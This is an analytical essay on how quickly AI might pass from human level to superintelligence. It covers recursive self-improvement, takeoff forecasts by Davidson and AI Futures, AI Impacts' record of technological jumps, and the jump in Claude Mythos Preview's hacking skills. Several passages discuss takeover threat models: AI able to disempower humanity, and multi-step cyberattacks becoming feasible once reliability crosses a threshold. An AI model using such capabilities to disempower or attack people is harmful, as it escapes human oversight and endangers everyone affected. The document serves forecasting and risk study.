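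The comparison between chimpanzees and people supports sudden effects, but it doesn't support a jump in the underlying ability, because brains grew gradually. AI models have also grown fourfold several times. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and an unofficial estimate gives GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion. That is 1,200 times as many, or about five fourfold increases. The models improved enormously, but no single increase made a difference like the one between chimpanzees and people. There may still be a threshold ahead, but size alone doesn't seem to be enough to cross it.

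Yudkowsky and Soares's main conclusion is that superintelligence would kill everyone whether it arrived quickly or slowly. They argue that the possibility of thresholds is a reason to act early, because little time may remain once AI is slightly better than people at everything.

### Feedback from AI research

The other main argument for a quick passage is I. J. Good's, that AI will speed up AI research. This would produce fast, continuous growth, so the passage could be quick without a jump.

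Suppose AI does all of a company's research and the company has a fixed number of chips. Each time its software becomes twice as efficient, it can run twice as many AI researchers. What happens next depends on how much harder the next doubling is:

- If it takes 1.4 times as much research as the last one, it takes 0.7 times as long (1.4 / 2), and progress accelerates.
- If it takes 2.4 times as much research, it takes 1.2 times as long, and progress slows down.

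If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 19 months in the first case and 13 years in the second. The example's assumptions favor the feedback argument, because twice as many researchers would also want twice as many chips for their experiments.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI research suits current models unusually well. Unlike mathematicians, who want to understand their subject, AI companies mostly want methods that work, and they can test whether a change makes training more efficient. Models can also check their results in mathematics, where AI went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026.

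One reader, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work lies in defining a measure that AI can't game. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) suggests several such measures, including how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model that knows only what people had written by 1700 could work out general relativity. Text prediction is already central to training, but a model can get better at it without getting better at deciding what to study. METR's November tests support Wu's objection, since models did much worse at designing evaluations than at tasks a program could score.

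### Why the passage might be slow

The economist Robin Hanson has disputed Yudkowsky's account since an online debate in 2008. Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills and much accumulated knowledge, and that most innovations are small and spread quickly between competitors. To pull away, one project would therefore have to improve faster than the rest of the world combined. Yudkowsky later cited AlphaGo Zero, which played itself for three days, without learning from human games, and overtook the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. This shows that a general method can replace a lot of accumulated knowledge in one game with fixed rules, but it doesn't show the same for science or politics.

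Hanson's argument is mainly about whether one project would leave the others behind. He also thought that an economy of simulated human brains might double every month or so. So even if he is right, the world as a whole could pass through the intermediate levels very quickly.

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argues that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving itself, somebody will probably build one that is mediocre at it, because a slightly worse version usually comes first. That mediocre system will already have changed the world. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At today's growth of about 3% a year, a doubling takes over 20 years, so even this "slow" takeoff would be faster than any economic growth in history.

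In response to the comparison with apes, Christiano also argued that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so their weakness at both is poor evidence of how hard those abilities were to produce. Once the abilities began to help our ancestors survive, evolution improved them quickly. AI companies have been trying to build useful systems all along, so they are less likely to discover a large, easy improvement that everyone had ignored. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that companies also overlook things, and that a missing ability such as long-term memory may have little value until it is good enough to work with all the others.

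The argument about slightly worse versions establishes that they come before the dangerous one, but not how long before. If a company improves its internal model every two weeks, the slightly worse version may come only two weeks earlier, and the public may never see that version.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more basic objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He argues that ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones, that a process can move only as fast as its slowest essential part, and that exponential growth eventually meets physical limits. Computer chips are a standard example of ideas becoming harder to find. Economists have estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

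This example is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it sounds. Chips went through roughly 20 doublings in that period, so each doubling needed only about 15% more researchers than the one before. If every doubling also doubled the number of AI researchers, the supply of research would grow much faster than the difficulty. But chip researchers could not multiply in that way, and ideas for improving software may run out faster than ideas for improving hardware did. The calculation also doesn't answer Thorstad's other two points. Genewein and colleagues similarly note that frictions normally turn explosive growth into an S-shaped curve, but they say nobody knows at what point growth would slow for automated AI research.

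### Bottlenecks above human level

Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, written when GPT-4 was new, applies the slow case to the range above human level. It defines intermediate superintelligence as the point where AI modestly exceeds people at almost all economically meaningful tasks, and predicts that this period will last "years (if not decades)".

The essay explains why a small gain in ability can have large effects. If a programmer's plan has twice as many steps as it needs, and each step takes twice as long as it should, the project takes four times as long. In a large project these losses multiply through many layers of planning, so a job that is impossible for one worker can be easy for a slightly more able one. AI could therefore go from incompetent to highly competent at a task in a single generation. But tasks differ in difficulty, so AI would master them one at a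 time, probably ending with complex and original work.

AI research includes both kinds of task, and researchers also have to wait for training runs. A million copies of Einstein would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for results. The essay leaves open whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive at AI research as people are. Three times would be plausible if each new result mostly requires a lot of straightforward work, and a thousand if people keep missing discoveries that the available data already support.

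Patel has since offered an example of a missed discovery. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2015 instead of 2017. If so, AI that connected existing ideas more reliably could have saved two years. But this is one example, chosen with hindsight, and saving two years on one invention doesn't imply a thousandfold speedup.

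The essay also suggests that machines have less of an advantage at complex, open-ended work than at arithmetic or chess, perhaps because such work becomes explosively harder beyond human level. Its evidence was that computers were still poor at software engineering and original problems, which is now out of date. Its point about waiting for experiments holds up better, although Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to judge how thoroughly METR looked.

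### From a fifth of cognitive work to all of it

Several researchers have tried to quantify these arguments. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. He weighted the tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably automate the tasks within a year if they prioritised it.

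Davidson first estimated how much more effective compute the second system would need to train. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, or four factors of ten, but he thought anything from one to eight was plausible. He then calculated how quickly effective compute would grow, adding one consideration at a time:

| Version of the estimate | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, at half a factor of ten a year | 8 |
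| A more careful treatment of investment and its bottlenecks | 12 |
| AI also speeds up research and the economy | 5 |
| The gap is smaller if human-level AI is easy to train | 4 |
| AI may automate AI research before most other work | 3 |

The 10th and 90th percentiles of the final simulation are 0.8 and 12.5 years. To allow for what the model leaves out, Davidson widened this range to 0.3–20 years but kept the median of 3 years.

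The starting point is well below human level, so most of those three years come before the intermediate range. Davidson also expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI in less than a year. He reasoned that human-level AI would increase the effort going into software research more than tenfold, and that software was already doubling in efficiency about once a year.

He also thought that by the time AI could replace all human cognitive work, it could very likely disempower humanity if it wanted to. If so, the intermediate levels might hardly exist, and any useful warning would have to come while AI was still taking over the last human jobs.

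The model assumes that AI improves continuously with research effort, so its results aren't evidence against a jump. It also ignores delays in putting AI to use. AI Futures notes that computation and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it would cross Davidson's best-guess gap in four years without help from AI.

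### Converting research years into calendar time

Kokotajlo and Lifland's April 2025 forecast, written for the scenario AI 2027, covers more of the range above human level. For each step between two milestones, they estimated how many years human researchers would need without AI help or additional computing power. They then divided each estimate by the progress multiplier, which rises as the AI improves.

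The step from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher takes four human-only years, and the multiplier rises from 5 to 25. At a constant 5, the step would take 0.8 calendar years, and at a constant 25 it would take 0.16. If the multiplier rises by the same factor with each equal piece of work, the time is

$$T = \frac{H}{\ln(b/a)}\left(\frac{1}{a}-\frac{1}{b}\right)$$

where $H$ is the number of human-only years and the multiplier rises from $a$ to $b$. With the numbers above,

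$$T = \frac{4}{\ln 5}\left(\frac{1}{5}-\frac{1}{25}\right) \approx 0.4 \text{ years}$$

The first human-only year of work takes about two months and the last takes 18 days. If the multiplier instead rises by equal amounts, from 5 to 10 to 15 and so on, the step takes 0.32 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own simulation gives a median of 0.3 years. This is slightly lower than the first calculation, partly because they allow a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, in which case the step takes no time. The median estimate from four outside forecasters was 0.55 years.

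The same formula can be applied to the later steps:

| Step | Human-only years | Multiplier | Calendar months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 4.8 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 3.6 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to ASI | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 |
| **Total** | **118** | | **10.3** |

In the forecast, more than a century of human research thus fits into less than a year. The forecast includes diminishing returns, since each step takes nearly five times as much human work as the one before. The steps still get shorter because the multipliers rise faster than the amount of work.

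The result is only as reliable as the estimates of human-only years, which have very wide ranges. For the second step, Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range is 2.3 to 380 human-only years, and the upper end would take about six calendar years. For the last step, the upper end is a million human-only years, which would take nearly 1,700 calendar years. Their 80% range for the arrival of ASI therefore runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100.

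### Research judgement against harder ideas

AI Futures replaced this method in December 2025. In the new model, the length of a takeoff depends mainly on research taste, or judgement about experiments. Once AI has automated coding, speeding up coding further adds little, because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. With better judgement, the company learns more from each experiment. If AI's judgement improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, each doubling of the research speedup takes less time than the last.

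In the earlier forecast, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, improvements in judgement alone make each doubling take 1.2 times as long as the one before, so the process slows down. But doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and 17% are at least as explosive as the earlier forecast. The example of the company with a fixed number of chips uses the same two ratios, 0.7 and 1.2.

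A growing supply of chips can keep progress going even when better judgement alone would not. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to ASI in less than a year, and a 43% chance of doing so in less than three years. Lifland raised these estimates to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on making chips. So in December 2025, he thought the transition was much more likely to take more than a year than less.

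### Measured and guessed inputs

AI Futures says that only some of its inputs come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The same is true of the older models.

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Past growth in computation and software efficiency | measured, with more uncertainty about software |
| Length of task that AI can complete | measured, though poorly for the newest models |
| Length of task that would show AI can automate coding | guessed |
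| Effective compute between 20% and 100% of cognitive tasks | guessed, with weak evidence from biology and machine learning |
| Human-only years between milestones | guessed |
| How quickly AI's research judgement improves | extrapolated from how fast AI passed through the human range at other tasks |
| How quickly ideas get harder to find above human level | extrapolated from research by people |
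| Current speed-up in AI progress | estimated at one company, with a wide range |

Forecasts can shift as much from a changed guess as from new data. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one because he was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone makes the milestone arrive about six months earlier. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubted whether any finite horizon corresponded to an automated coder. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, which is more clearly connected to the milestone.

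How long the intermediate levels would last depends on properties of AI systems that nobody has built. People have to guess these properties or extend trends from weaker AI, and the best measurements are of AI that is still below full automation.

### Forecasts in late 2026

METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled changed several forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. Unless companies deliberately slow down, they now expect a superhuman AI researcher, which could take over AI research, in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI, which matches top experts at virtually everything, will arrive before 2028. If both arrived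 on that schedule, less than a year would separate them.

Lifland and colleagues used simple extrapolations to estimate that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They also kept only the simulations from their existing model that matched the new acceleration, which gave a median of February 2027. I trust that date less than the others because it comes from a small, unusual subset of simulations, and the model had just made a bad prediction. When they also required the simulations to match a lower estimate of the acceleration in May, the date moved later.

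Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He warns that small differences in acceleration can move the dates a lot. METR's estimate of the current acceleration is uncertain enough to allow very different futures.

Christiano now expects a faster passage through the intermediate levels than many people who once disagreed with him. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. He still expects continuous progress, but thinks increasingly automated research will make it rapid. But world output is nowhere near doubling in four years, so superintelligence in 2027 would probably rule out a slow takeoff by his 2018 definition, unless the economy took several more years to respond.

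In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) is less convinced. Lambert thinks the culture around the leading companies amplifies concern about AI, and points out that the main risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when expected.

The clearest disagreement is between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher, in a discussion Patel hosted in November (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at above 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20%.

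Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mainly over whether AI could keep improving itself on a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect this feedback loop to continue through many orders of magnitude and fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects weaknesses such as AI's need for large amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly after that.

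METR's report can't settle whether the intermediate levels would last months or years, because Anthropic's supply of chips was growing during the period it covers and people were still doing much of the research. The next year should provide better evidence. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. For the same year, Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, and his median for full automation is 2040.

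## What the record shows about sudden jumps

The forecasts for 2027 mostly assume that AI will keep improving continuously, even if very quickly. Past progress in AI and other technologies gives some evidence about how safe that assumption is, but using that evidence requires a way to measure the size of a jump.

### Measuring a jump in years

One way to measure a sudden jump is to count how many years the same progress would have taken at the old rate. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, gives an example. Suppose a technology has been gaining 2 units a year, and the record five years ago was 600 units. A new invention now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the invention arrived 95 years early.

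This method doesn't require knowing what a unit is worth, but it does require an assumption about how the old trend would have continued. Suppose the only earlier record was 100 units, set 250 years before the record of 600. A straight line through those two points rises by 2 units a year. Exponential growth of about 0.7% a year fits them equally well, but would have gone from 600 to 800 in 40 years instead of 100, making the invention 35 years early instead of 95. A third record from halfway between the two could show which trend fits better, since the straight line gives 350 units at that point and the exponential curve about 245.

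As with the Epoch index, stretching the vertical axis changes the answer only if someone then draws a new straight line on it.

The SS Great Eastern, a steamship launched in 1858, shows how much the choice of curve can matter. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts estimates that it was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they followed the trend in British warships, which the group used as a stand-in for all ships. Warship size had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that would have become vertical in the late 1860s.

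### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts looked for jumps where it expected to find them. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, it collected around ninety suggestions from readers, friends, image searches for abrupt graphs and a public bounty, then kept the cases for which it could find data. Because the search favored jumps, the results are a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar technologies.

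The group studied 38 trends. Twenty had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had at least one of more than a century. Many of these trends were so noisy or sparse that a surprising record meant little. After setting those aside, the group found ten events that clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its trend. The table shows seven of them.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead |
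|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
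| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found that jumps were more frequent in measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures (4.6 per trend compared with 0.7). A jump in one feature can also make the practical gain look larger than it is. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Many AI benchmarks also measure a single narrow feature.

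Jumps also tended to happen alongside lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply, and in 14 of them, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden gain in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress soon afterwards.

The most useful pattern for AI is a jump that happens when some other ability crosses a threshold. Aeroplanes gradually became faster after 1903, but they did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The record then reflected sixteen years of gains in speed all at once. An AI's hacking could similarly become faster and cheaper for years while frequent mistakes stopped it from completing an attack, and those gains would begin to matter once it was reliable enough. Grace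 thinks people who had followed the speed and range of rockets could have predicted the jump from intercontinental missiles. The equivalent for AI would be to track speed and reliability separately before an AI can complete an attack.

These findings are hard to turn into odds for AI. The trends averaged one large, clear jump per thousand years, but that figure includes long periods in which hardly anything happened. Of all new records, 1.4% were large, clear jumps. If that percentage applied to a field that set 50 records a year, the field would have about an even chance of such a jump each year. It probably doesn't apply, because frequent records tend to be small improvements.

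Neither of the two AI trends in the study jumped ahead by even ten years' worth of progress. Ratings of the best chess program rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a result four years ahead of the trend stood out to Grace. The other trend was image recognition, where the neural network AlexNet made a famous advance in 2012. AI Impacts had only two earlier years of competition results to compare it with.

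### How long AI took to cross the human range

AI Impacts also estimated how long AI took to go from the level of a human beginner to that of the best people. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives the estimate for chess, and the group has published similar estimates for other tasks.

Chess programs played at beginner level by 1957 and passed the highest human rating in 2006. The 1957 date is approximate because it comes from an unsourced graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

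*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) found a similarly long crossing. AI Impacts timed the crossing in two more games, in *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), and in labelling photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection (AI Impacts, 2020).

| Task | Range crossed | Years |
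|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner to better than the best person | about 49 |
| Draughts | beginner to better than the best person | about 38 |
| Go | beginner to better than the best person | over 30 |
| StarCraft | beginner to high professional | about 21 |
| ImageNet | untrained person to trained person | 3 |

These figures count against a view Yudkowsky has defended, that the least and most intelligent people are close together on a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees. On that view, AI should have gone from beginner to champion almost at once. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* concludes that the human range is large relative to the range below it, but doesn't estimate how much room there is above human level.

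Progress through the last part of the human range can still be quick. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) that Go programs advanced in six months from never having won a game against a professional to beating a world champion. This looked sudden to people who started watching when AI reached professional level, but those who had followed it since the 1980s had seen decades of progress before the fast finish.

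The number of years AI takes to get good at a task depends on how much effort people put in as well as how hard the task is. Few people worked on chess programs in the 1960s, and their computers were extremely slow. AI companies now spend far more, so the decades that board games took are a poor guide to how long AI would need for other tasks today.

The variation between people also doesn't show how hard it is to improve on them. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine is easy to design or improve. Harmful mutations could likewise create large differences between people with nearly identical brains, whether or not it would be easy to build a brain better than the best human one.

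### Sudden gains in language models

Language models seemed to provide clearer evidence of jumps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks at which models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then did well. On a set of arithmetic problems, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores.

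Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring produced many of these jumps. Suppose an answer has ten digits and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If its errors are independent, its chance of a correct answer is its per-digit accuracy raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy on each digit | Chance that all ten are right |
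|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left column rises steadily, while the right column stays near zero for a long time and then shoots up. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, most of the sudden gains became gradual. They also found that over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving no credit unless the model rated the right option highest. They could create apparent jumps in image models too, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

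Some sudden gains remain even when scoring gives partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On several tests, models scored no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level, and then they improved. This also happened with scores that gave credit for assigning a higher probability to the right answer. Text prediction can therefore improve smoothly without showing when a particular ability begins.

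Partial credit helps evaluators see an ability coming, but the consequences can still be sudden. An attacker who completes nine of the ten steps needed to break into a network has not broken in. If each step has to succeed, the right column describes the danger, though the left column is still useful as a warning.

### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills, which may have been a sudden jump in a dangerous ability. A cyberattack usually requires finding a flaw in software and exploiting it, for instance to run the attacker's code. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence on the model's ability to find flaws and its ability to exploit known ones.

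Epoch AI measured exploitation with its cybersecurity score, which combines about fifteen benchmarks. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, and the trend covers little more than a year, but Anthropic's own tests also showed a large gain. Mythos Preview could often turn a flaw into a way of running arbitrary code, which earlier models could rarely do.

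The jump was easy to miss at first. Some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, and several benchmarks were too easy to show that the stronger version was better than GPT-5.5. Newer, harder tests showed the difference.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. We would expect this pattern, since a small gain at each step makes a large difference over a long attack. In one of the institute's simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

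The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model to secure software, so people were also searching much harder. Epoch AI found no benchmark that could show whether the rise came from a more capable model or from more searching, because no test of finding flaws in source code was still hard enough.

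The evidence from individual cases is mixed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos Preview to be as capable as elite security researchers. But the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. Other AI tools had already searched curl, so there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantage in finding flaws was probably fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious.

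Whether Mythos Preview was ahead of trend also depends on whether progress is plotted against calendar time or model size. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model was not a break in the trend given its larger size and the time since earlier models, but that the renewed ability to build larger models was effectively a break. Calendar time matters more to defenders, who had seven months less to prepare than the trend implied. Model size could be more useful for predicting the next such gain.

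### Faster growth without a jump

AI can also get far ahead of an old trend without any single model jumping. Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its general capability index rose by about 8 points a year until 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. After one year at the faster rate, the best model would be 7 points above the old trend, or about ten months ahead of it. After two years it would be 21 months ahead, three times Mythos Preview's lead over the trend in exploitation.

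Part of this acceleration may come from the tests, since new benchmarks favoured what reasoning models do best. METR's time horizon also began to grow faster in 2024, but this may not be independent confirmation. The change came at about the point where models had mastered METR's shortest tasks and moved on to a different set of longer ones. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would look like acceleration. Genewein and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report's finding that models have recently improved faster on many benchmarks, but that finding may have the same weakness.

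Forecasters were nevertheless surprised by how much AI could do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A forecaster would have done well by assuming that the leaders' six-month predictions would take six to 18 months to come true. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

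Small errors in a growth rate are enough to cause misses like these. Suppose a forecaster expects the time horizon to double every seven months, as it did in METR's original study, but it actually doubles every four. The forecaster expects it to be 6 times as long after 18 months, and it is 23 times as long. The forecast would be too low by a factor of almost four even if every model were exactly on the faster trend.

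Some forecasts were accurate. In the survey of 2025 forecasts that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast was nearly exact for FrontierMath (40%, against an actual 40.7%) and for a test of AI research skills. It was 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Forecasters who do well one year can still be surprised the next, as happened with FrontierMath in 2026.

### How far the evidence reaches above human level

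Chess is one of the few fields with a long record of machine performance both below and above human level. From 1957 to 2006, the best program gained about 43 rating points a year. From 2006 to 2020, it gained about 47. The pace almost didn't change after programs passed the best human player, which counts against the idea that something special happens at human level. The comparison is rough, because the early ratings are uncertain and the later ones come from games between programs.

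People designed each new chess program, however, just as they designed each improvement to the technologies in AI Impacts' study. The group warns that past rates are a weaker guide to the future if AI starts to improve in a substantially different way, such as by improving itself. Evidence from AI companies that have automated much of their research is more relevant, but it covers only a short period.

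Two findings depend less on who does the research. Gains can build up unseen until some other ability passes a threshold, and small improvements at each step can suddenly make a long task possible. Both could happen at any level of ability, including in an AI already well above human level at most of the skills a takeover requires.

The lack of large jumps in AI so far is also weak reassurance because AI Impacts counted only jumps that put a technology at least ten years ahead of trend. On the rough figures for human variation, ASI is about six tenfold gains in effective compute above the best humans. At one tenfold gain a year, a single leap across that distance would put AI six years ahead of trend, too little for AI Impacts to have counted it.
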